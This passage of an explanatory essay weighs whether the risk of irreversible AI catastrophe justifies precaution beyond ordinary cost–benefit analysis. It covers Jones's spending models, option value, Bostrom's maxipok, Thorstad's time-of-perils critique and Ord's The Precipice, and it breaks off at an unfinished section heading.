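# Irreversible AI catastrophe and the case for precaution beyond cost–benefit analysis

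## What irreversibility changes in a cost–benefit analysis

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause such a catastrophe. Some of them also argue that, because nobody recovers from extinction, a government deciding whether to slow AI down should not weigh the danger against lost growth and delayed medicines in the ordinary way. Three texts shaped this argument: Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME magazine article (2023) calling for a shutdown of AI development.

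Cost–benefit analysis, the ordinary way to choose among policies, adds up each policy's expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money. The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000 counts as a loss of $10. This procedure does not obviously fail for extinction, because economists have long had a way to include death in the calculation.

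### The price of a 1% risk

Cost–benefit analysts put a monetary value on preventing deaths by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people's choices imply they would pay to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. United States agencies use a figure of about that size when they write safety rules.

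In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the value of a statistical life to AI. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000). Because the money would protect decades of remaining life, Jones spreads the spending over time. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

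In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period (ten years in the baseline), after which AI either kills everyone or does not. They should spend on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as in consumption. At that point, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. With values that Jones regards as low, this gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. His baseline uses less conservative assumptions: the risk is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

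Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it. None of these figures includes any value for future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis can justify heavy spending to prevent catastrophes without counting future generations.

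Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19 as a check on intuition. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI at least that high. He concedes there is little reason to think the 4% was optimal, so the comparison is evidence of how much a country will give up to reduce a risk, which may be more or less than it should. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk from AI.

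Irreversibility plays almost no part in this analysis. Each person in the model cares about their chance of dying, which is 1% whether AI has a 1% probability of killing everyone or is certain to kill one person in a hundred while the rest survive. Jones made this point in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and added that many people feel the two cases should not count as equal.

### A loss with no later chapters

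Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, tried to say why they differ. His Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), starts from the formula by which economists usually add up welfare over time:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing it yields, ρ is the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted, and E denotes expected value. Leigh focuses on S_t, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a depression or a war, consumption falls for some years and then recovers. In an extinction, S_t falls to 0 permanently, so every later term of the sum is zero. Leigh therefore holds that extinction differs "in structure, not only in scale". A government can repeal a bad policy and a ruined country can rebuild,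 but after extinction no one is left to repair the damage.

How much is lost depends on the discount rate ρ and on whether lives that never begin count as a loss. Leigh thinks the usual rates of 3 to 5% make little sense for lives, because at 5% one person today outweighs 8 billion people living 500 years from now.

He still supports using cost–benefit analysis. He grants that nobody can state the probabilities as an insurer can, and that this makes expected values harder to use, but he argues that without the method economists would lose a disciplined way to weigh the size of the loss. He wants them to also ask how each new technology changes the yearly chance of extinction. A society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has, in his words, made "a much less impressive bargain than the national accounts suggest".

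The structural difference Leigh describes is in what is at stake. The procedure for weighing it is the same, since S enters the formula with a probability attached like everything else. As the word "bargain" implies, a large enough gain in consumption can still outweigh a small enough rise in the risk.

### Option value

Irreversibility affects a cost–benefit analysis in a second way, even when the stakes are small. An irreversible act destroys option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. The standard example is wild land, which a developer can still build on next year if it is left alone but cannot return to wilderness after building.

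Christian Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and cannot be undone. It will pay either 4 or nothing, with even odds, and by next year everyone will know which. Building now has an expected value of (½ × 4) − 1 = 1, against 0 for never building, so a simple comparison favours building. Now suppose the decision-maker can wait a year, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain today.

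| Choice | If the project pays 4 | If it pays nothing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then build whatever the news | 2.7 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, then build only on good news | 2.7 | 0 | 1.35 |

Waiting has an average payoff of 1.35, compared with 1 for going ahead now. Delay alone would reduce the payoff to 0.9, so the whole advantage comes from being able to drop the project on bad news. Environmental economists call the difference between the last two rows, 0.45, the quasi-option value. It can never be negative, because a person who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as one who must choose beforehand. Fisher (1997) stresses in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Someone who cared only about the average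 payoff would still wait.

This gives a respectable argument for delaying AI. If building a dangerous system is irreversible and holding off is not, then holding off has a value that a plain comparison of expected gains leaves out. But the argument has limits. In Traeger's example, waiting stops being worthwhile once a gain next year is worth less than two-thirds of the same gain today. Delay also lacks this extra value if there is nothing to learn, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost–benefit analysis, makes explicit. The same chapter notes that climate policy has irreversibility on both sides, because neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the old climate can be recovered. Delaying AI can also cause irreversible harm, because people may die while a treatment is delayed. Those deaths are central to Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch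 superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains).

### What "beyond cost–benefit" can mean

People who say that extinction lies beyond cost–benefit analysis may hold any of three positions that are easy to confuse. Asking what would change their minds shows which one they hold.

**Some arguments apply the same method to far larger stakes.** Jones and Leigh both argue this way, as does anyone who appeals to option value. The catastrophe dominates the calculation because it is so bad, but the verdict still depends on the numbers. In his 2023 paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Under his preferred assumptions about risk aversion, the answer was between about 2% and 5%, since people who are already rich gain little from more wealth. He then supposed that AI would also halve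 the death rate. The acceptable risk rose to between 26% and 29%, because longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units and the gain does not fade as people get richer. When he also cut the discount rate on the future to almost zero, the acceptable risk passed 90%. Larger stakes can therefore favour taking the risk, and an advocate of precaution who relies on them has to accept the result when they do.

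Some critics object to weighing costs against benefits at all and propose a different decision rule. The best-known candidate is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious or irreversible harm before its probability is established. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how these rules vary in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures, which an economist could accept without changing how they do cost–benefit analysis. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

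Philosophers who want something more exact often turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities and is hard to defend as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 in the good case and 6 in the bad case, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the good case is 99% likely.

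In a 2006 paper that draws on John Rawls, Stephen Gardiner confined maximin to cases that meet four conditions: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The condition about gains is hard to apply to AI because it depends on what the gains are. People can perhaps do without faster growth in a country that is already rich, but they plainly care about another century of life, which is the gain in Jones's more optimistic case. The condition about probabilities is also disputable. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and one can read that as a rough probability or as a sign that nobody has one.

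Lexical priority is stricter. It ranks one aim so far above others that no amount of the others can outweigh it, as a dictionary puts every word starting with A before any word starting with B. Unlike maximin, it can still take probabilities into account. A person who gives lexical priority to avoiding extinction may compare a 2% risk with a 1% risk, but will give up any amount of growth or medicine to get from 2% to 1%, and would do the same to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Few people would defend giving up that much for so small a reduction. Jonathan Aldred's reading of Gardiner comes close, though, since he takes some outcomes to be so bad that no gain can make up for them.

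The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005), makes the main objection to rules of this kind, which is that inaction also carries risks. Strict testing keeps harmful drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for good ones, so a principle that forbids any serious risk forbids both strict testing and the lack of it. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make the related complaint that appeals to precaution in climate ethics tend to assume a safe and fairly cheap alternative is available.

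Gardiner's version partly avoids the problem of forbidding every option. It requires threats to be realistic, which excludes the merely imaginable disasters that someone can always attribute to a precaution. Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on this requirement. When every option has an intolerable worst case, Gardiner's conditions aren't met and the rule doesn't apply. That is better than forbidding everything, but it doesn't help a government that must decide. Anyone who uses maximin to argue against AI therefore has to show that the worst case of stopping or slowing down is one people could tolerate.

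The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "sacred value" for something that a community refuses to trade for ordinary goods such as money and considers shameful even to price. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator choosing between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose the child. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

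This finding describes how people judge and doesn't show that they judge well. It matters here because refusing to consider a trade can sound the same as concluding that the trade is bad. An advocate who won't say how much growth she would give up for a safer future may hold survival sacred, or may think the answer so lopsided that calculating it is a waste of time. To find out which, one could ask her about a risk of one in a trillion, or about the patients who would die during a delay. The second question puts lives on both sides, and Tetlock's readers did not mind an administrator thinking hard about that kind of choice.

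## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and the maxipok rule: why safety outweighs speed

Either side of a trade-off can include the lives of people who don't yet exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could exist if humanity spread beyond the solar system, and asked how many of those lives are lost with each moment of delay. In the first few pages, he seems to argue for going as fast as possible.

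Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has some 3 billion seconds, so that is roughly 10^29 lives per second. His second estimate, for readers who doubt that a computer program could be a person, assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10^23 people at a time, and a loss of over 10^13 (ten trillion) lives per second.

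Taken alone, these numbers are a reason to hurry. Bringing space colonisation forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, and hardly any charity could do as much good. The argument depends on the impersonal view, on which possible future lives count as well as existing ones. It doesn't depend on utilitarianism in any narrow sense, because someone who values friendship or noble character reaches the same conclusion if she adds up value across people and doesn't discount it for coming later.

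### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom then brings in the chance that colonisation never happens. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce value V each year for T years. A delay of d years loses d × V. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.01 × T × V. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion, d is 10 million. Hence his claim that a single percentage point of risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (This treats survival as nearly certain. If it is less likely, delay costs even less, because it holds up a future that might not have arrived.)

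V cancels out, so the ten trillion lives per second that seemed to favor haste have no bearing on the choice between speed and safety. Safety takes priority because people can delay a technology by decades, whereas the future could last for billions of years. By this reckoning, a fifty-year halt to AI would be justified if it lowered the risk by five millionths of a percentage point. Ord's estimate of the loss from a year's delay is also tiny.

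The size of V does matter when reducing risk is weighed against something else, such as medicine or growth for people alive today. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) made this comparison on cautious assumptions, with no space travel and no simulated minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the future holds about 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives.

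So the stakes outweigh every ordinary cost. Bostrom tells utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", which sounds like lexical priority, but he reaches that conclusion through an expected-value calculation. With T at a billion years, he would have to refuse a 20-million-year delay that reduced existential risk by one percentage point.

The result is also more sensitive to discounting than it looks. Bostrom may be right that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting of future goods. But at a constant rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay removes about 1% of the value of everything that follows, so a percentage point of safety justifies one year of delay instead of 10 million. His conclusion therefore requires something like Andrew Leigh's refusal to discount lives at the usual rates.

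### The people alive now

On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of our choices count, so the trillions who might otherwise be born are left out. Extinction would have taken an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom places that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes extinction a very important concern on this view but not a dominating one.

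However, Bostrom adds that some people alive today might survive to enjoy a colonised universe if technology can halt ageing. Because technological forecasts have been so poor, he thinks it unwarranted to put the chance below, say, 1%. If extra centuries of life and greater mental powers don't become less valuable as they accumulate, the stakes for existing people are astronomical too. A total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. But existing people benefit only if they live until the technology arrives, so a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

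This is a serious restriction. Jones's trade of extinction risk against a halved death rate is one such weighing, and Bostrom's 2026 timing model is another. The conclusion that safety outweighs speed follows only for people who hold the impersonal view, and the argument gives other voters no reason to accept a 10-million-year delay.

### Maxipok

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom turns the conclusion into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it for choices made out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. He calls it at best a rule of thumb for helping altruists set priorities, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end.

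Maxipok's name echoes maximin, but the two rules can lead to opposite choices. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, because a physical process that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could destroy the Earth tomorrow. The worst outcome of every option is therefore extinction. Bostrom observes that under maximin we should all start partying, because we should choose whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it takes probabilities into account.

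An OK outcome requires more than survival. Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, if it reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or if it reaches maturity in good shape but later permanently ruins its prospects. One of his examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Someone who follows maxipok can therefore support a very long halt to AI development but must oppose a permanent one.

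### Futures that are neither near-best nor near-worthless

A rule that sorts outcomes into OK and not OK ignores the differences among the OK ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) describes a hypothetical case where this goes wrong. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

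If the future without a world government has a value of 1, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting has 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Accepting gains 0.01 from the lower risk and loses 0.05 from the worse future, yet maxipok favours it. For the world government to have the higher expected value, it would have to reduce the future's value by less than 1% or remove a risk of more than 5%.

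MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok would be sound if futures fell into two clusters, one near-best and one near-worthless, and no action could put us anywhere between them. They call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom described a similar condition in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best course over time.

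Possible futures may not cluster at the extremes of value. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Several groups might divide up space, some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could land anywhere between the extremes. MacAskill and Assadi add that someone unsure whether futures cluster should usually expect a spread, since averaging a two-peaked distribution with a smoother one fills in the middle.

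These middling differences would matter little if they faded, but they could last through lock-in, in which values, institutions or power become effectively permanent. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check that its goals had not drifted. Star systems may be easy to defend across interstellar distances, so whoever settles them first may keep them. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

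Defenders of maxipok have two replies. The first is that a single case can't refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other simple rule. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival powers may agree not to end the world long before they agree on which values should govern it. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on how to steer towards good futures, takes a similarly sympathetic view and treats avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient. The second reply is that most lock-ins that rule out the best futures would eliminate nearly all of the value those futures could have had. A lock-in that leaves less than a tenth of the possible value already counts as an existential catastrophe, so preventing it is already part of following maxipok.

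The second reply is plausible for a brutal and permanent tyranny, but it can't cover a 5% loss without stretching "existential catastrophe" to mean any lasting disappointment. The first reply seems right, but it limits the use of maxipok in arguments about AI. If the rule has exceptions, and policies with lasting political side effects are among them, then anyone who proposes to hold AI back through a powerful global authority can't rely on the rule and has to estimate the side effects. MacAskill and Assadi are open to delay, and the actions they suggest include international agreements that would postpone artificial general intelligence and give people longer to deliberate.

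### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Bostrom's 10 million years presuppose that a humanity which survives the present danger will probably last for a billion years or so. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, asks what happens if it won't. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, borrows a simple model from Ord in which each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

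v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is one in six, the expected future is five centuries long. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds 0.01 × v ÷ (1/6) = 0.06v, or about six years. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century.

A higher assumed risk makes the gain smaller. At a constant risk of 2% per century, the same percentage point would add 50 years, because the people it saved would be less likely to meet another catastrophe soon afterwards. This is awkward for anyone who says both that we are in great danger and that preventing it has astronomical value. Assuming that later centuries will be better than ours doesn't help much either. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth (to 18%) is worth half as much as the present century.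 If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth four and a half centuries like ours.

What would rescue the large numbers is a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but soon drops and stays low. Thorstad works out the value of the same cut, from 20% to 18% in this century only, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
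|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of danger has to be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad doubts both. If new technology is what makes this century dangerous, he sees no obvious reason for later technology to be safer. He finds that the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk becomes small, but he objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. He sets aside the argument that superintelligence itself might end the dangerous period by bringing other risks under control. That is a large omission in the case of AI, since many who want to delay superintelligence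 expect a safe version to do this.

Six expected years for eight billion people is still 48 billion years of life, so Thorstad's model leaves plenty of reason to prevent catastrophes. He accepts this, and told Pierson and Gibert on their bioethics podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that preparing for pandemics is worthwhile, but that preventing malaria might be worth more without the vast numbers.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Bostrom's figures strongly support this reply. If there is a 1% chance that his picture of the future is right, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 100,000 years of delay. That falls to about six years only if we give his picture a probability of less than one in a million. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics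 of Existential Risks* also argues that Thorstad's result depends on putting the odds of lasting safety at essentially zero.

Thorstad responded in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. He argues that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, and that most such scenarios deserve almost no credence. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would give a probability below 10^−100. The time of perils also combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay down without exception for a million years or more. Chappell replies that people start with different views about what is implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default until someone argues him out of it.

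Chappell has the stronger argument, at least on the numbers. People have proposed ways for humanity to become safe, such as settling so many star systems that no single disaster reaches them all, while nobody has proposed a way for the carols to come about. Putting humanity's chance of becoming safe at one in a million is therefore very confident. But Thorstad is right that the 1% figure needs an argument, and the arguments so far are short.

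Thorstad also objects to the first step of Bostrom's essay, the head count. As Mathers (2025) summarises the objection in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, so we can't assume that future people will fill whatever space they have. Ryan Greenblatt replied in the same discussion that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, for which today's birth rates are a poor guide. Either way, the size of the future population affects how safety compares with malaria nets, but it cancels out when comparing safety with speed.

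### Tiny chances of enormous value

If a 1% chance of vast stakes is enough, a chance of one in a trillion might be too. Bostrom supposes that a mature civilisation could support 10^52 lives, gives that figure only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers an action that lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20, or 10^30 lives. Bostrom gives a smaller total, 10^20 lives, which supports the same point. He writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest such reduction is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

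Philosophers call this fanaticism. On this view, even a tiny probability of a large enough good outweighs any certain benefit, so extremely unlikely outcomes end up determining what we should do. Some accept this, but most people who encounter the billion-lives example take it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

Hilary Greaves and MacAskill answer that the case for protecting the long-term future doesn't rely on such tiny chances. They suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. Among thinkers who would ignore very small probabilities, Condorcet set the threshold at around 1 in 100,000 and Borel at one in a million, while the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton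 sets it at 5 × 10^−16. The estimate therefore roughly equals the strictest of these thresholds and is well above the others. Thorstad responds in Reflective Altruism that the chance shrinks once one multiplies it by the probability that the time of perils is real, and again by the probability that the right moral and decision theories favour acting on it. That seems a fair worry about the astronomical payoff, but it has much less force against precaution by a government that thinks AI has a several per cent chance of killing everyone alive.

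A more thorough solution is to deny that value can grow without limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a version in which an outcome's value always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. If that ceiling is M, a chance p of any outcome is worth at most p × M, which for small enough p is less than the value given up to pursue it. The idea has intuitive appeal. If a hundred billion people were living freely and happily on an unspoiled Earth, few of us would swap that for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however much better it was.

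The ceiling on value would also help maxipok, because if it is low enough, most surviving civilisations end up close to it. But it can't be so low that we are already near it, or there would be little left to gain by surviving. The ceiling also has a serious drawback, because the good an act does today would depend on how many people have lived well in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems irrelevant to what anyone should do now. If there are a great many such people, our own contribution covers only a short stretch of the value curve, and that stretch is nearly straight. Someone who thinks value is bounded would then act much like someone who thinks it is unbounded, and the problem of tiny probabilities would return.

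Bad outcomes are the worst problem for the view that goodness has a ceiling. It is hard to believe that badness has a floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Suppose, then, that badness has no floor, but goodness has a ceiling and the happy Earth is already close to it. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so a universe filled entirely with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Any probability of such a universe above one in 10^22 would make human survival worse in expectation than extinction. A person who adopted the ceiling to keep tiny probabilities from deciding her choices would then have to favour extinction because of a tiny probability.

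## Ord's The Precipice: keeping humanity's options open

Bostrom's argument is most persuasive to people who already give moral weight to possible future lives. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who came to the subject from work on global health and poverty, wanted a case that people with other moral views could accept. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes alongside extinction. He gives five reasons for making prevention a global priority, and only one of them resembles Bostrom's.

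### Five reasons to care

An existential catastrophe would kill people alive now or ruin their lives, which is reason enough for most of us to want to avoid it. It would also prevent trillions of future people from living good lives and producing art and knowledge. Bostrom bases his case on this second reason, and Ord has said it moves him most.

Ord also argues that we may owe it to past generations to pass on what they left us. Roughly a hundred billion people lived before us and built up the knowledge and prosperity we inherited, and we cannot repay them. He also appeals to virtue. If we think of humanity as a single agent, a civilisation that gambles its whole future for quick gains is imprudent in the way a reckless teenager is. Ord's last reason is that if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, our extinction would leave nobody to understand it.

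Theron Pummer, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that moral views agree as widely as this list suggests. Virtue ethics and duty-based ethics are broad traditions, and Ord takes one fairly narrow consideration from each. Other considerations point the opposite way. For example, many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. If we deflect an asteroid that would have killed everyone, many people will then live good lives, but some will live lives so wretched that they are not worth living, and we will have helped to cause those lives. Someone who takes the distinction between causing and allowing harm seriously might still deflect the asteroid, but think the duty to do so is weaker than Ord supposes.

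The procreation asymmetry is more damaging to Ord's argument. On this view, it is bad to create a person whose life will be miserable, but not good to create one whose life will be happy. Each new generation then adds something bad and nothing good to outweigh it. Ord can still argue from the interests of present people, since the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible, but he can no longer claim that nearly every moral view also favors a long future.

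The five reasons also don't settle how much we should give up for safety. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books complained that Ord never says, and that giving the future undiscounted weight threatens to make us "moral slaves to that future". In the constant-risk model that Thorstad borrowed from Ord, the safer we already are, the more we ought to give up for further safety, which is indeed odd. A one-in-six risk per century leaves humanity an expected six centuries, counting this one. Halving the risk permanently raises that to 12, a gain of six. Halving it again gains 12 more, and the next halving gains 24. Thorstad found small gains because he considered cuts that last a single century, but Ord wants permanent ones.

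In practice, Ord asks for very little. He wants the world to spend at least as much on preventing technological self-destruction as it spends on ice cream. It currently spends less than 0.001% of its output on prevention.

### No second chance

People manage most dangers by making mistakes and correcting them, but Ord writes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error". He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials and ten failures to pin down a one per cent risk, but a single existential catastrophe would end the trials. Politics has the same problem, because voters usually demand reform after a disaster they can remember.

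Near misses help a little in estimating the risk of catastrophe. In October 1962, American ships were dropping warning charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, near Cuba. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The episode is good evidence that a nuclear war could have started that day, but we can't calculate a frequency from it.

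In 2020 Ord nevertheless put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Artificial intelligence accounted for most of that risk, at one in ten. He reached that figure by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century with a 20% chance that it would end in catastrophe. He put engineered pandemics at about one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. These figures are one person's careful judgements, and Pummer notes that a reader more sceptical of such estimates could put the total at one in 1,000.

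Foresight has its own dangers. Ord conceded to Fitch that institutions that must never fail even once may overreach without anyone noticing, and so reduce humanity's potential in a different way.

Ord has since become more hopeful about trial and error with AI. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he pointed out that AI has improved gradually enough for people to see what weaker systems do and adjust. But he worries that AI systems will take over AI research and compress, say, five years of progress into one. Society might then skip the model that would have caused serious but survivable harm, and so not learn from it.

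### Safety first, and no hurry

*The Precipice* argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Ord writes of this step: "This is the task of our time. The rest can wait." Humanity should then enter the Long Reflection, a period for working out what kind of future would be best, before trying to bring that future about.

Every year of waiting puts more galaxies beyond our reach, because the universe is expanding. *The Precipice* concludes that this doesn't call for a "grand strategy of haste", since the loss is only about one part in five billion a year. A fifty-year halt would lose one part in 100 million. At that rate, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's figure.

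But the figure of one part in five billion counts only the galaxies lost by waiting and leaves out what people alive now would lose. Someone with cancer, for example, might die before a better treatment arrives. The objection to Bostrom about people alive now therefore also applies here. Ord told Fitch that technology's benefits have so far greatly exceeded its everyday harms, so he doesn't think delay is harmless to them.

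### Can survivors change their minds?

Ord responds to people who doubt that creating happy lives is good by asking how sure they are. Someone may be fairly confident of the procreation asymmetry and still give some weight to the view that a long, happy future would be enormously good. If humanity survives, it can still end itself peacefully should it later become convinced of the asymmetry, whereas nobody can undo extinction now if the asymmetry is false. This is the economists' argument from option value, applied to waiting for moral knowledge.

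Let p be the chance that a long future would be good, and let G be its value if it is. Suppose our descendants could always find out whether it would be good, and stop in time if not. Survival would then be worth p × G and extinction would be worth 0, so survival would be the better choice however small p is.

Pummer objects that they might not be able to stop. Survival can also lock humanity into a terrible future, with no early escape through extinction. Let q be the chance of that, and L how bad it would be. Survival is now worth

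(1 − q) × p × G − q × L

which can be negative. If q is 1% and p is one half, survival remains the better bet unless the terrible future is more than about fifty times as bad as the good one is good. Fifty may sound like a comfortable margin, but Pummer gives a reason to doubt it. Perhaps no number of wonderful lives can make up for certain kinds of misery. In that case even a future with trillions of flourishing people and one miserable person per century would be very bad. He suspects that the full calculation might favour avoiding extinction by only a narrow margin.

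A related essay, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, argues that in the worst futures the agents in charge would be indifferent or malicious, so they would be the least likely to choose extinction later. It recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and does not recommend extinction.

Pummer seems right that survival alone doesn't keep options open. But Ord can answer much of the objection, because he already counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. His argument is better read as a case against every irreversible state, including extinction. On that reading it applies especially strongly to AI, since Pummer thinks permanent dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks.

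### What a democracy would pay for

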